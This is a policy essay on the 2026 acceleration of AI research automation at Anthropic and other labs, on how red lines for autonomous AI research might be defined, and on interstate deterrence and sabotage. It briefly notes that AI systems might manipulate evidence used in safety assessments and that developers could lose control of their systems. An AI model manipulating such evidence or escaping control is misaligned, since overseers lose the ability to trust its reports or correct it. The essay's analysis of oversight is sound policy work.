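
None of these tests measures how fast a whole laboratory is progressing. METR staff studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and about fifteen interviews with employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

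The published part of the evidence rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3.

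Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR compared two periods, whereas a speed-up from AI compares research with AI to the same research without it. If the estimate means that AI produced 80% of the extra progress, and the pace rose from 1 to 2, then AI contributed 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast.

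This is close to what Anthropic believed in August, when it said publicly that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Readers of the public version could easily have assumed that the speed-up was much further below two.

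An acceleration of this size would imply that individual researchers had become far more productive. Anthropic's research staff had estimated in March that AI made them about four times as productive, but by the autumn informal reports put the figure at about twelve, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, derives a similar figure from the overall acceleration. If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power supplies the rest of the progress. If researchers' labour and computing power matter about equally in finding those algorithms, labour must have become four to nine times as effective. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, which brings the estimate to around ten.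 Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of its pretraining loss. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. METR would have expected the improvement to slow under the usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power.

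The cause of the sevenfold change is unclear. New ideas from human researchers, better data or a larger investment in pretraining could all have contributed. OpenAI says an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, so it does not attribute the acceleration to date to automation. A faster fall in loss also need not bring an equally large gain in what a model can do.

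### Chinese laboratories

Nearly all of this information concerns American companies. Bodkin and colleagues take their figures for the share of code written by AI from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their other measures of automated research from Anthropic and OpenAI. No Chinese laboratory has a comparable series of widely known figures on its code, the research tasks that AI leads or the pace of its progress. There is also no well-known Chinese counterpart to METR's assessment, in which outsiders looked at a company's internal data.

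If a company discloses little about automating its research, that is weak evidence that it has automated little. A Chinese company can use coding agents for research without telling anyone and may see no advantage in publishing the results. Anthropic, by contrast, had reasons to disclose, because it had investors to inform and a public case to make for slowing down AI development.

The difference matters for deterrence because the two sides would have very different public evidence about each other. IT之家 reported the 26% figure in Chinese the day Anthropic published it. An American official seeking the equivalent figure for a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou would have to rely on intelligence or guess from the models the laboratory released.

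### How small the steps were

Averaged over time, the published changes look gradual:

| Measure | Start | End | Average rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of new code at Google | Over 25%, October 2024 | 75%, April 2026 | About 3 points |
| Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic | Low single digits, February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | About 5 points |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | About 4 points |

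A rise of three to five points in a month would be hard to call a crisis, and no company announced that people had stopped making decisions. People at Anthropic went from writing code to reviewing it, then to directing agents and approving their work, and the whole company probably didn't move from one stage to the next on a single day.

But some changes were sharper than the averages suggest. Output per engineer at Anthropic began to climb after four flat years and, if the published figures are comparable, jumped from eight to 45 times the 2024 level within one quarter. Even specialists did not expect the change in pace. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula relates labour and computing power to progress, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

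People inside and outside Anthropic could also have disagreed about whether they were watching one large step or many small ones. According to Mowshowitz, someone who followed only Anthropic's released models could have seen a single jump when Mythos arrived and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. With the unreleased models included, the data show a sustained acceleration.

Publication adds a further delay. In September 2026, Anthropic released its figures for the share of work that Claude leads. The share had been less than 1% seven months earlier, and it had already reached 26% by the time a foreign government could read the figures.

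## Where assistance ends and autonomy begins

Even with complete information about a rival laboratory, a government would have to decide what counts as autonomous research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider research autonomous when people no longer take part in it. Other proposals draw the line where people stop giving approval, where AI does a certain share of the work, where progress reaches a certain pace, or where an AI system passes a certain test. A laboratory can cross one of these lines while still well short of another.

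Scientists from China and Western countries, meeting in Beijing in March 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, called for a rule against AI systems copying or improving themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". If the rule required only approval, an AI system could do all the work as long as somebody had agreed to it. Requiring assistance as well means that a person has to contribute something, but the statement sets no minimum. A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that it was still unclear what would make approval meaningful.

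The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asked for "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, as quoted in *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a blog post skeptical that such efforts will work. The call leaves governments to draft the lines. If they chose approval as their line, they would have to define approval before anyone could verify it.

### Five possible boundaries

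A ban on research without any human involvement draws the line at the point where people can no longer slow the work down. A laboratory can very easily avoid crossing that line by giving one employee a small job. If AI systems that work around the clock pause for an hour each morning while someone chooses among their proposals, the laboratory loses about 4% of its research time and its research still counts as AI-assisted.

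A ban on unapproved research addresses human control, because someone must be able to refuse. But a laboratory can comply by making approval quick or broad. A person who approves 200 experiments in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and a single approval could cover months of work if it amounts to "continue until the model improves". The ban therefore has to specify whether people must approve each action, each training run or each project. It would also need some test of whether they understand what they are approving, such as the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

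A threshold set at a fixed share of code or tasks measures how much labour has moved from people to machines. The share is easier to count, but it depends on which tasks are listed. If AI leads 45 of a laboratory's 50 research tasks, its share is 90%. If the laboratory then adds to the list ten minor tasks that people do, the share falls to 75%, although the research has not changed.

Clymer and colleagues avoid this counting problem by asking how much a laboratory depends on AI. On their definition, AI agents automate most of its research and engineering once losing them would hurt productivity more than laying off half of the engineers and researchers. This comparison has to be estimated, because no laboratory will lay off half its staff to test it. Losing half the staff would probably reduce output by at most half, so a laboratory crosses the threshold once AI more than doubles what its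 researchers produce. If Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift is right, Anthropic had crossed it by mid-2026. Rush's more sceptical assumptions give a 1.6-fold uplift, which would put the company below it.

A red line set at a fixed speed-up comes closest to what rivals fear, because faster progress can turn a lead of months into one of years, no matter who does which task. But a laboratory can dispute the baseline or credit the gain to extra chips, and the gain becomes visible only after the research that produced it. The laboratory could also hold its pace at 1.9 times the baseline to stay under a limit of two, though this would give its rivals part of what they wanted.

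A red line based on test results can give warning before anyone uses a system for research. But a laboratory can stay below the line by testing carelessly, since a model does worse with poor tools or too little time. Tests also measure what a system can do rather than how people use it, and a laboratory with a very capable system might still direct it closely.

Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at Chinese and Western institutions, define a second threshold in terms of capability. AI agents would cross it if they could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training and no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. Because the definition allows for some human help, a laboratory could not avoid the threshold by keeping one token employee.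 The group describes both thresholds as tools for communication, not triggers for action.

### Hard cases

The table applies four of the boundaries to five arrangements, assuming that AI does all the work not assigned to people in the description. In the last arrangement, AI at one organisation designs experiments, and AI at another runs them and sends back the results. The table omits the speed-up boundary because the answer would depend only on how fast the research went.

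| Arrangement | Is there no human involvement? | Is there no human approval? | Does AI write over 90% of the code? | Can AI run the whole process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person approves every training run without reading anything | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| People set one goal a quarter | No | Yes, unless the goal counts as approval | Yes | Yes, once it has a goal |
| AI writes 99% of the code, but people choose each experiment | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
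| The process runs unattended for a week, and people then review it | Yes, for that week | Yes, unless someone approved the week in advance | Yes | Yes |
| Two organisations each automate half of the process | Not at either one alone | Only if results pass between them without anyone's consent | Depends on who writes the code | Not at either one alone |

A person who approves everything without reading it gives the explicit approval that the Beijing statement requires, but hardly any assistance. Their role still has some value because they could refuse a training run if someone else warned them about it, but they would not discover a problem themselves.

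People who set one goal a quarter have more influence, because they decide whether the AI systems work on better medicines or better weapons. But as research speeds up, more of it happens between their decisions. At ten times the ordinary pace, a quarter contains two and a half years of progress. A rule requiring people to decide something every quarter would therefore become looser as AI improved, even if its wording stayed the same.

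The same is true of the unattended week, which would contain ten weeks of progress at ten times the ordinary pace. Reviewing the work afterwards, unlike approving it beforehand, may also mean depending on logs and analyses that the AI systems produced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that companies account for this once AI does much of the research behind their safety assessments, because AI systems might have manipulated the evidence.

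When people choose each experiment, they understand the research better than in any of the other arrangements, but the research may still be very fast. METR considered nearly the same case in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR thought progress could still accelerate massively if AI did all of the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people kept control of the overall direction.

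How a rival judges these cases depends on which of the two dangers it fears. A state that fears losing a war to a faster competitor has little reason to care whether people chose the experiments. A state that fears a loss of control has good reason to care, and might worry more about a slow laboratory where nobody reads anything than about a fast one where people understand every step. A speed-up boundary therefore suits the fear of defeat, while a demanding approval boundary suits the fear of losing control. The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction rests on both fears, so neither boundary would cover it completely.

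Splitting the work between two organisations exploits what Altman calls an incomplete line. Each organisation can truthfully say that its AI does only part of the research. A defender could apply the line to the whole process instead of to each organisation, but it would then have to find out what the organisations exchange and decide which of them to threaten. The arrangement might also be innocent, since companies often buy AI services from other companies.

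### Precision and the danger behind the line

A government could try to close these gaps by adding detail, such as a maximum interval between reviews or a rule for joint projects. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report the objection that as a red line becomes more concrete, it corresponds less closely to the danger it is meant to prevent. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 AI researchers, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier companies.

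AI research could drift from assistance to autonomy even under a limit of seven days between reviews. One laboratory could always meet the limit while its reviews became a formality. Another might break it when a small, harmless experiment ran for eight days over a long holiday. A defender that punished every violation would then punish the second laboratory and not the first, though only the first had stopped reviewing its research properly.

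Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were split on whether red lines were a good idea. One employee of a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Others thought enforcement would probably require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. A former employee of a frontier company worried that a line set too early would hold back useful work and one set too late would be useless. Another frontier researcher thought AI might reach a threshold without much happening, which would make the people who set it look silly.

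Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company had automated its research, and five clearly preferred this to fixed thresholds. But a company's reports to its own government would not necessarily reach a rival government, so such reports would not by themselves help a defender monitor a red line.

The interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited a non-random sample of 182 people. They also used Claude to sort the transcripts by position, and only one member of the team developed the themes for the rest of the analysis. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that laboratories reported in 2026, which could have changed some minds in either direction.

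### The companies' own thresholds

Frontier companies have had to draw such lines themselves, because their safety policies tie precautions to certain capability levels. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in two ways. The company's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the pace of progress could double, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

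Much of AI research could be automated without a model passing the replacement test. A model that could do the jobs of 95% of the researchers would fail, as would one that could do all of their jobs at six times the cost. The doubling test is meant to detect a laboratory that has accelerated dramatically while still employing human researchers.

A doubling in Anthropic's sense applies to the combined progress from computing power and algorithms, so algorithmic progress must more than double in pace if computing power grows at its usual rate. The company gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, a laboratory would make two years of this progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power only tripled, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which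 is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. If AI only doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the combined gain would be 3 × 9 = 27, which is one and a half years of progress at the baseline rate.

The baseline can also move. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little and with the fastest pace it has sustained for at least three generations of models when AI did contribute little. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company was fairly confident in August that its speed-up in 2025 had come from factors other than AI. If, hypothetically, it had sustained 1.3 times its earlier pace without much help from AI, it would have to reach 2.6 times that earlier pace to meet the threshold. A company's view of why it sped up in one year can therefore raise the threshold for the next.

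OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined a "high" level of AI self-improvement, at which a model helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. At the "critical" level, the model is a superhuman research scientist or lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. This fivefold acceleration is much larger than Anthropic's doubling. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had one level for AI progress substantially faster than historical rates and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

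In October 2026, the forecasting service FutureSearch reported that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon listed both of its levels as not reached. FutureSearch gave about a 31% chance that the company would report crossing one by the end of 2027. OpenAI had already announced its automated research intern, but the announcement did not settle whether the intern met a milestone that called for an "autonomous" system. FutureSearch put the probability at 43%, mainly because "autonomous" was so ambiguous.

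### A survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026, Anthropic had difficulty determining whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a capability threshold. Its policy at the time set the threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had scored so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

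The main question was whether the model could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven of the sixteen employees chose the lowest available answer, that this was unlikely (a less than 50% chance). Anthropic contacted the five who had answered differently and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

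METR found several faults with this. The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50%, so 16 people who each thought the chance was 45% would have appeared to agree that the model was below the line. The survey's title and introduction made clear that Anthropic would use it to decide on the threshold, which could have nudged people toward lower answers. Following up only with those who gave the more worrying answers could have had the same effect, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR considered it inaccurate to count that person as having said no.

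METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. It still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but based this on evidence from outside the report. The public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field, and METR had tested it separately. A foreign government could use the same two kinds of evidence to assess a released model, but it would have neither for a model that a laboratory used only internally.

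### Whether the thresholds loosened

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research since first setting one. In March 2025, it split the threshold in two, one for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. The July 2026 version has no entry-level threshold, so a model could do everything a junior researcher does without meeting any threshold for automated research.

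The company also changed what it promised. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of how its competitors behaved. It now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a line.

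Anthropic dropped the entry-level line but not all of its safeguards, and some apply earlier under the new policy than they would have under the old one. Crossing the line would have required the company to identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic had already decided to publish sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the line. The new policy also has a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage.

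In a smaller revision in April 2026, Anthropic clarified what it meant by "doubling". The February text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said that it meant doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and that the substance of the policy had not changed. But the distinction mattered, because its research staff had estimated a fourfold uplift in March. The company would probably have met a threshold based on productivity already, but it was still some way from meeting the one based on capabilities.

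*Smokey, This is not 'Nam* treats this as a pattern. It says that when a dangerous capability appears, the result is "an argument about definitions after deployment" rather than the change people expected. For example, limits on giving AI agents internet access turned into discussions of permissions and monitoring while companies sold that access as a product. One commenter replied that people ignoring red lines is no argument against drawing them, just as murders do not make criminal law unnecessary. The blogger accepted red lines backed by enforcement, but feared that each ignored line would weaken the next.

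Anthropic's wording up to the summer of 2026 fits this reading fairly well. The August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, and Benzinga reported that the company was less confident in this than before, partly because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. Its later estimates rose toward two. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the company's published document on the model's abilities and risks) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in late September, and the card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7.

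METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. METR still found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. Cotra, who read the evidence in METR's accompanying assessment, thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold by November. All of them were judging roughly the same pace, but small differences in their estimates put it above or below the threshold of two.

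Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and announced in a second amendment on 10 November that it had. Zinner explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it believed, though with uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling.

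This is the clearest evidence against the view that a company will always redefine a threshold to avoid meeting it. Basing the decision on expectations also avoids some of the delay of waiting for benchmark results. Anthropic admitted in the same prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

But meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down, though the policy allows it to pause if it sees fit. At this level, the company plans to pursue ambitious security projects, systematically test how its models behave, keep a complete record of critical AI development that other AI systems search for signs of trouble, and publish risk reports with outside review. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. Techkoll's *Anthropic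 har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, criticised Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself.

Anthropic had met the threshold for automated research by its own definition, but it had not begun an intelligence recursion as *Superintelligence Strategy* defines one, because people still directed its research and approved the results. A rival government could read Anthropic's declaration about the threshold in a public filing but could not check it. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and its redactions prevented METR from describing the forecasts it had seen.

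## Does gradual automation defeat the red line?

A government whose red line was fully autonomous research would have had no reason to act on anything that laboratories reported in 2026, including Anthropic's announcement in November. Critics of deterrence fear that this could continue until it was too late to act. Their objections combine into an argument with five premises:

1. The rival draws its red line at fully autonomous AI research.
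2. Automation advances toward that point in small steps.
3. No single step is serious enough to justify a response.
4. Together, the steps give a dangerous advantage to the state that takes them.
5. The rival does not respond to the total either.

If all five are true, a state can gain the advantage the red line was meant to prevent without anyone trying to stop it.

### Whether the term fits

Strictly speaking, the gradual automation of AI research is not a salami tactic. Maass defines salami tactics as something a state uses deliberately to gain influence at a rival's expense. Laboratories automate research because they want better models and fear competition from other companies, many of them in the same country. They also publish figures that a government trying to evade a red line would keep secret.

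Yet most of the conditions that Maass expects to make salami tactics appealing are present. Retaliation is risky. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. The steps are hard to reverse, because sabotage can destroy chips but cannot make researchers forget a method. The steps also cost the government little, since private companies pay for them, much as private adventurers did some of Madison's work in Florida. Each step makes the next easier, because each model helps build its successor.

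Only one condition of salami tactics is clearly not met. A state using these tactics tries to persuade its rival that little more is to come, but OpenAI has published a target date for an automated AI researcher, and in September 2026 President Donald Trump said of the American lead over China, "we're going to keep it that way" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, Al Jazeera, 2026).

A defender that sees only the result may not care about the motive. In the model with p, R and K, motives matter mainly because they affect p, the probability that the challenger will continue to the end. A state with limited territorial aims stops once it has what it wants, so an innocent explanation lowers p. A commercial explanation does not lower p, because a company that automates research to beat its competitors has good reason to automate the remaining tasks too. The defender can believe the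 company's stated motives and still expect it to continue. The danger of losing control also does not depend on hostile intent, since a well-meaning developer could build a system that it could not control.

Intent matters more for how the challenger reacts to a threat. A government can call off the next step if it plans every step itself, but if companies are taking the steps, it has to restrain those companies first. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis suggests the government may be reluctant to do so for fear of hurting its own chance of winning. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity, but expects its government to take a more active role if China begins to sabotage American projects. In an unplanned campaign, there is also nobody keeping the steps small. The challenger in Fearon's model chooses slices just small enough for the defender to accept, whereas a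 laboratory uses whatever it manages to build.

Both sides may also be automating in small steps at the same time. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to catch up on self-improving AI. By November the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (Thibodeau, 2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Taking territory necessarily leaves the other state with less, but if two states automate at the same rate, the balance between them may not change. A government will also struggle to present automated research as an outrage while its own companies are openly attempting it. If it issues a threat anyway, it should expect its rival to issue the same one.

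### A line at full autonomy

The first premise is true of the best-known example of a red line, but not of the whole proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Abecassis notes that the proposal aims to deter any "destabilizing" AI project, a term *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define precisely. Its appendix lists highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities alongside autonomous research. A defender could use either of the first two as its trigger and respond while people were still directing the research.

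One of Abecassis's two main objections to waiting for full autonomy is that the line comes too late, because a recursion might move too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. If that proved wrong, they add, inspections could help states enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. But rivals would not have this help against a state that has not yet agreed to inspections.

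His other objection is that progress toward the line is too smooth, and the reply about timing does not address it. A recursion that took three years would give a rival more time to act than one that took three weeks, but fewer sudden changes to act on. Delaney sees a similar trade-off. If AI takes off too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it takes off too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. He thinks a takeoff between these extremes, lasting months to years, would probably give China time to respond.

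### Small steps and sudden jumps

In Delaney's version of the argument, the slices are added chips and larger training runs. If computing power triples every year, as Kwa estimates, it grows by only about 10% a month but is nine times as large after two years. No particular number of chips stands out as the limit, so a red line set at any number would be what Altman calls arbitrary. A rival could still monitor the growth, because datacentres are so large and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out.

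Handing research tasks to AI is harder to observe because it can happen inside an existing datacentre. A rival that counted chips might miss it. Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, warns that computing power, chips and datacentres are poor proxies for progress if the important advances come from algorithms, model architectures or more efficient use of data. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

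Arnold expects progress to come in rapid spurts, which would contradict the second premise. Some changes in 2026 fit that description, such as the leap in code output per engineer at Anthropic and the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

But a jump helps a defender only if the defender learns of it in time. Anthropic's 45-fold figure covers July to September and appeared in November. OpenAI's record also came out in November, although the faster improvement had begun early in the year. A rival relying on publications would have learned of both jumps well after they started. The argument therefore survives if we weaken its second premise from requiring every step to be small to requiring that no step be both large and visible soon enough to act on.

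A large hidden step would be a fait accompli, as the missiles in Cuba would have been if Kennedy had not discovered them in time. The CSET report treats it as a real possibility that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. The report draws on a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, who broadly agreed that such scenarios were possible but did not agree on how likely they were.

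### Whether one step can justify a response

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney find nothing comparable in AI development, and ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved gradually toward superintelligence. They accept that for most countries the red line is building nuclear weapons, not using them, but they consider that line clear and visible too. It seems less clear than they suggest. Altman's examples of arbitrary and imprecise lines concern nuclear programs, and governments have argued for decades over whether Iran's was a weapons program.

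Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, raised the same objection in an earlier essay. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their view that a state could hardly have reliable enough intelligence about a rival's AI to justify starting a war, partly because there is "no obvious threshold" for an attack. Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead, or they might miss a powerful new model architecture and do nothing.

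Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that the first response need not be a war. Responses low on an escalation ladder have a much smaller K, the defender's loss from responding, so the defender needs less proof to use them. At the first stage of the two campaigns in the earlier table, the defender expected to lose 10 if it did nothing. It would not fight a war that meant losing 20, but a covert operation that meant losing 4 would be worth trying if it had more than a 40% chance of stopping the campaign. The third premise is therefore false if it means that no step can justify any response.

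Low-risk responses are usually weak. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. A covert operation may not have a 40% chance of stopping the whole campaign, and one that only delayed the next model by a month would achieve much less.

Hendrycks and Khoja also value early responses as messages about where the limit lies, which is in some tension with their claim that anonymous sabotage can deter. A laboratory can learn the limit only if it realises that it was attacked and works out why. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. If a run collapses in the same month that the laboratory enlarges a datacentre, adopts a new model and lets its agents work overnight without review, it will not know which of these to stop, even if it suspects sabotage. The defender of the red line would have to explain the attack, at least privately, and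 could then no longer easily deny it.

The RAND researchers also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter a challenger. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting a program "would entail essentially the same costs" as losing it to sabotage, so a state might as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. This is a good objection to demanding that a state stop developing AI, but it is weaker against a red line at an intelligence recursion, because a laboratory can comply by keeping people in charge of its research. That would slow its work somewhat, while an attack might end the whole project.

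### Ambiguity after unanswered steps

Hendrycks and Khoja defend imprecise lines with an example from cyber deterrence. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws also use deliberately vague words, such as "reasonable", to restrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some terms are too vague, and that a threat to respond to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would tell a rival very little. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has stated exactly what an aircraft would have to do before NATO shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never fire.

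In these examples, the challenger knowingly commits a distinct act. If Russia stops sending aircraft, the danger from those flights ends. Automation accumulates, however, so a laboratory that stops today keeps everything it has gained. It can also learn from each step that brings no response.

What the laboratory learns depends on what it believed about its rival at the start. Suppose full automation is ten equal steps away. The table gives the risk that each step will bring a response if no earlier step did, for three different starting beliefs.

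| The laboratory's belief | Step 1 | Step 6 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has a secret limit, equally likely to be at any step | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| There is an even chance that the rival has such a limit, and otherwise it will never respond | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| The rival has no limit but responds to each step with the same unknown probability | 50% | 14% | 9% |

In the first case, ambiguity deters more with every unanswered step, because fewer steps remain where the limit could be. In the second, the laboratory also becomes more confident that its rival is bluffing. After nine unanswered steps, it is 91% sure, and the last step looks only slightly riskier than the first. In the third, if every probability of a response seemed equally likely at the start, the risk that the next step draws a response is 1/(n + 2) after n unanswered steps, so it falls with each one.

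Ambiguity therefore works well against a laboratory that is sure a limit exists, but badly against one that is testing whether its rival is willing to respond. No state has announced a limit on automated research, so laboratories have little reason to be sure that one exists. However, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend ambiguity along with continual dialogue and early, limited responses, and even an occasional response would make a difference. In the third case, one response somewhere in the first nine steps would double the risk of the tenth, from 9% to 18%. Whether that would deter the laboratory depends on how much it would lose in an attack and how much it expects to gain from the step.

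### Whether the steps add up to a dangerous advantage

Mazarr accepts that progress will be gradual but draws the opposite conclusion from Abecassis. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will on the rest. Many gains would also take years to become useful, because someone has to validate a discovery or manufacture a product. Gradual progress makes a red line hard to enforce, but if Mazarr is right, it also makes one less necessary.

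Gradual automation does not by itself mean that the red line fails. In Fearon's model, the defender loses its whole territory in slices of 2%, and nothing dramatic happens until the end. Whether the other side can keep up matters more.

Wildeford and Delaney think China is only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Delaney stresses that the gap between the two countries matters, rather than when one of them reaches superintelligence. If Chinese systems always remain nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its independence.

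A commenter defending the proposal beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article replies that a small gap in time may still become a large gap in capability once research accelerates. Suppose China stays exactly six months behind. If both countries double their pace, those six months contain a year of ordinary progress, and at ten times the pace they contain five years. China could make every American advance six months later and still fall further behind in capability. It might not even manage that, because, as Delaney notes, its shortage of computing power could keep it from competing even with the same models. The commenter also suggests that stealing a model is a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap.

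At the pace of late 2026, this amounts to six more months of ordinary progress, which is unlikely to justify a war. The fourth premise becomes much stronger if research keeps accelerating. CSET describes four ways this might go, which differ in whether a red line at full autonomy would be useful.

| CSET's model | What happens as AI takes over more tasks | Whether research becomes fully autonomous |
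|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain speeds up the next, and AI far surpasses people | Yes, or very nearly |
| Fizzle | Research becomes more automated, but capabilities level off early | Possibly, with little danger |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI cannot do hold back the pace | No |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do, and progress may be very rapid | No |

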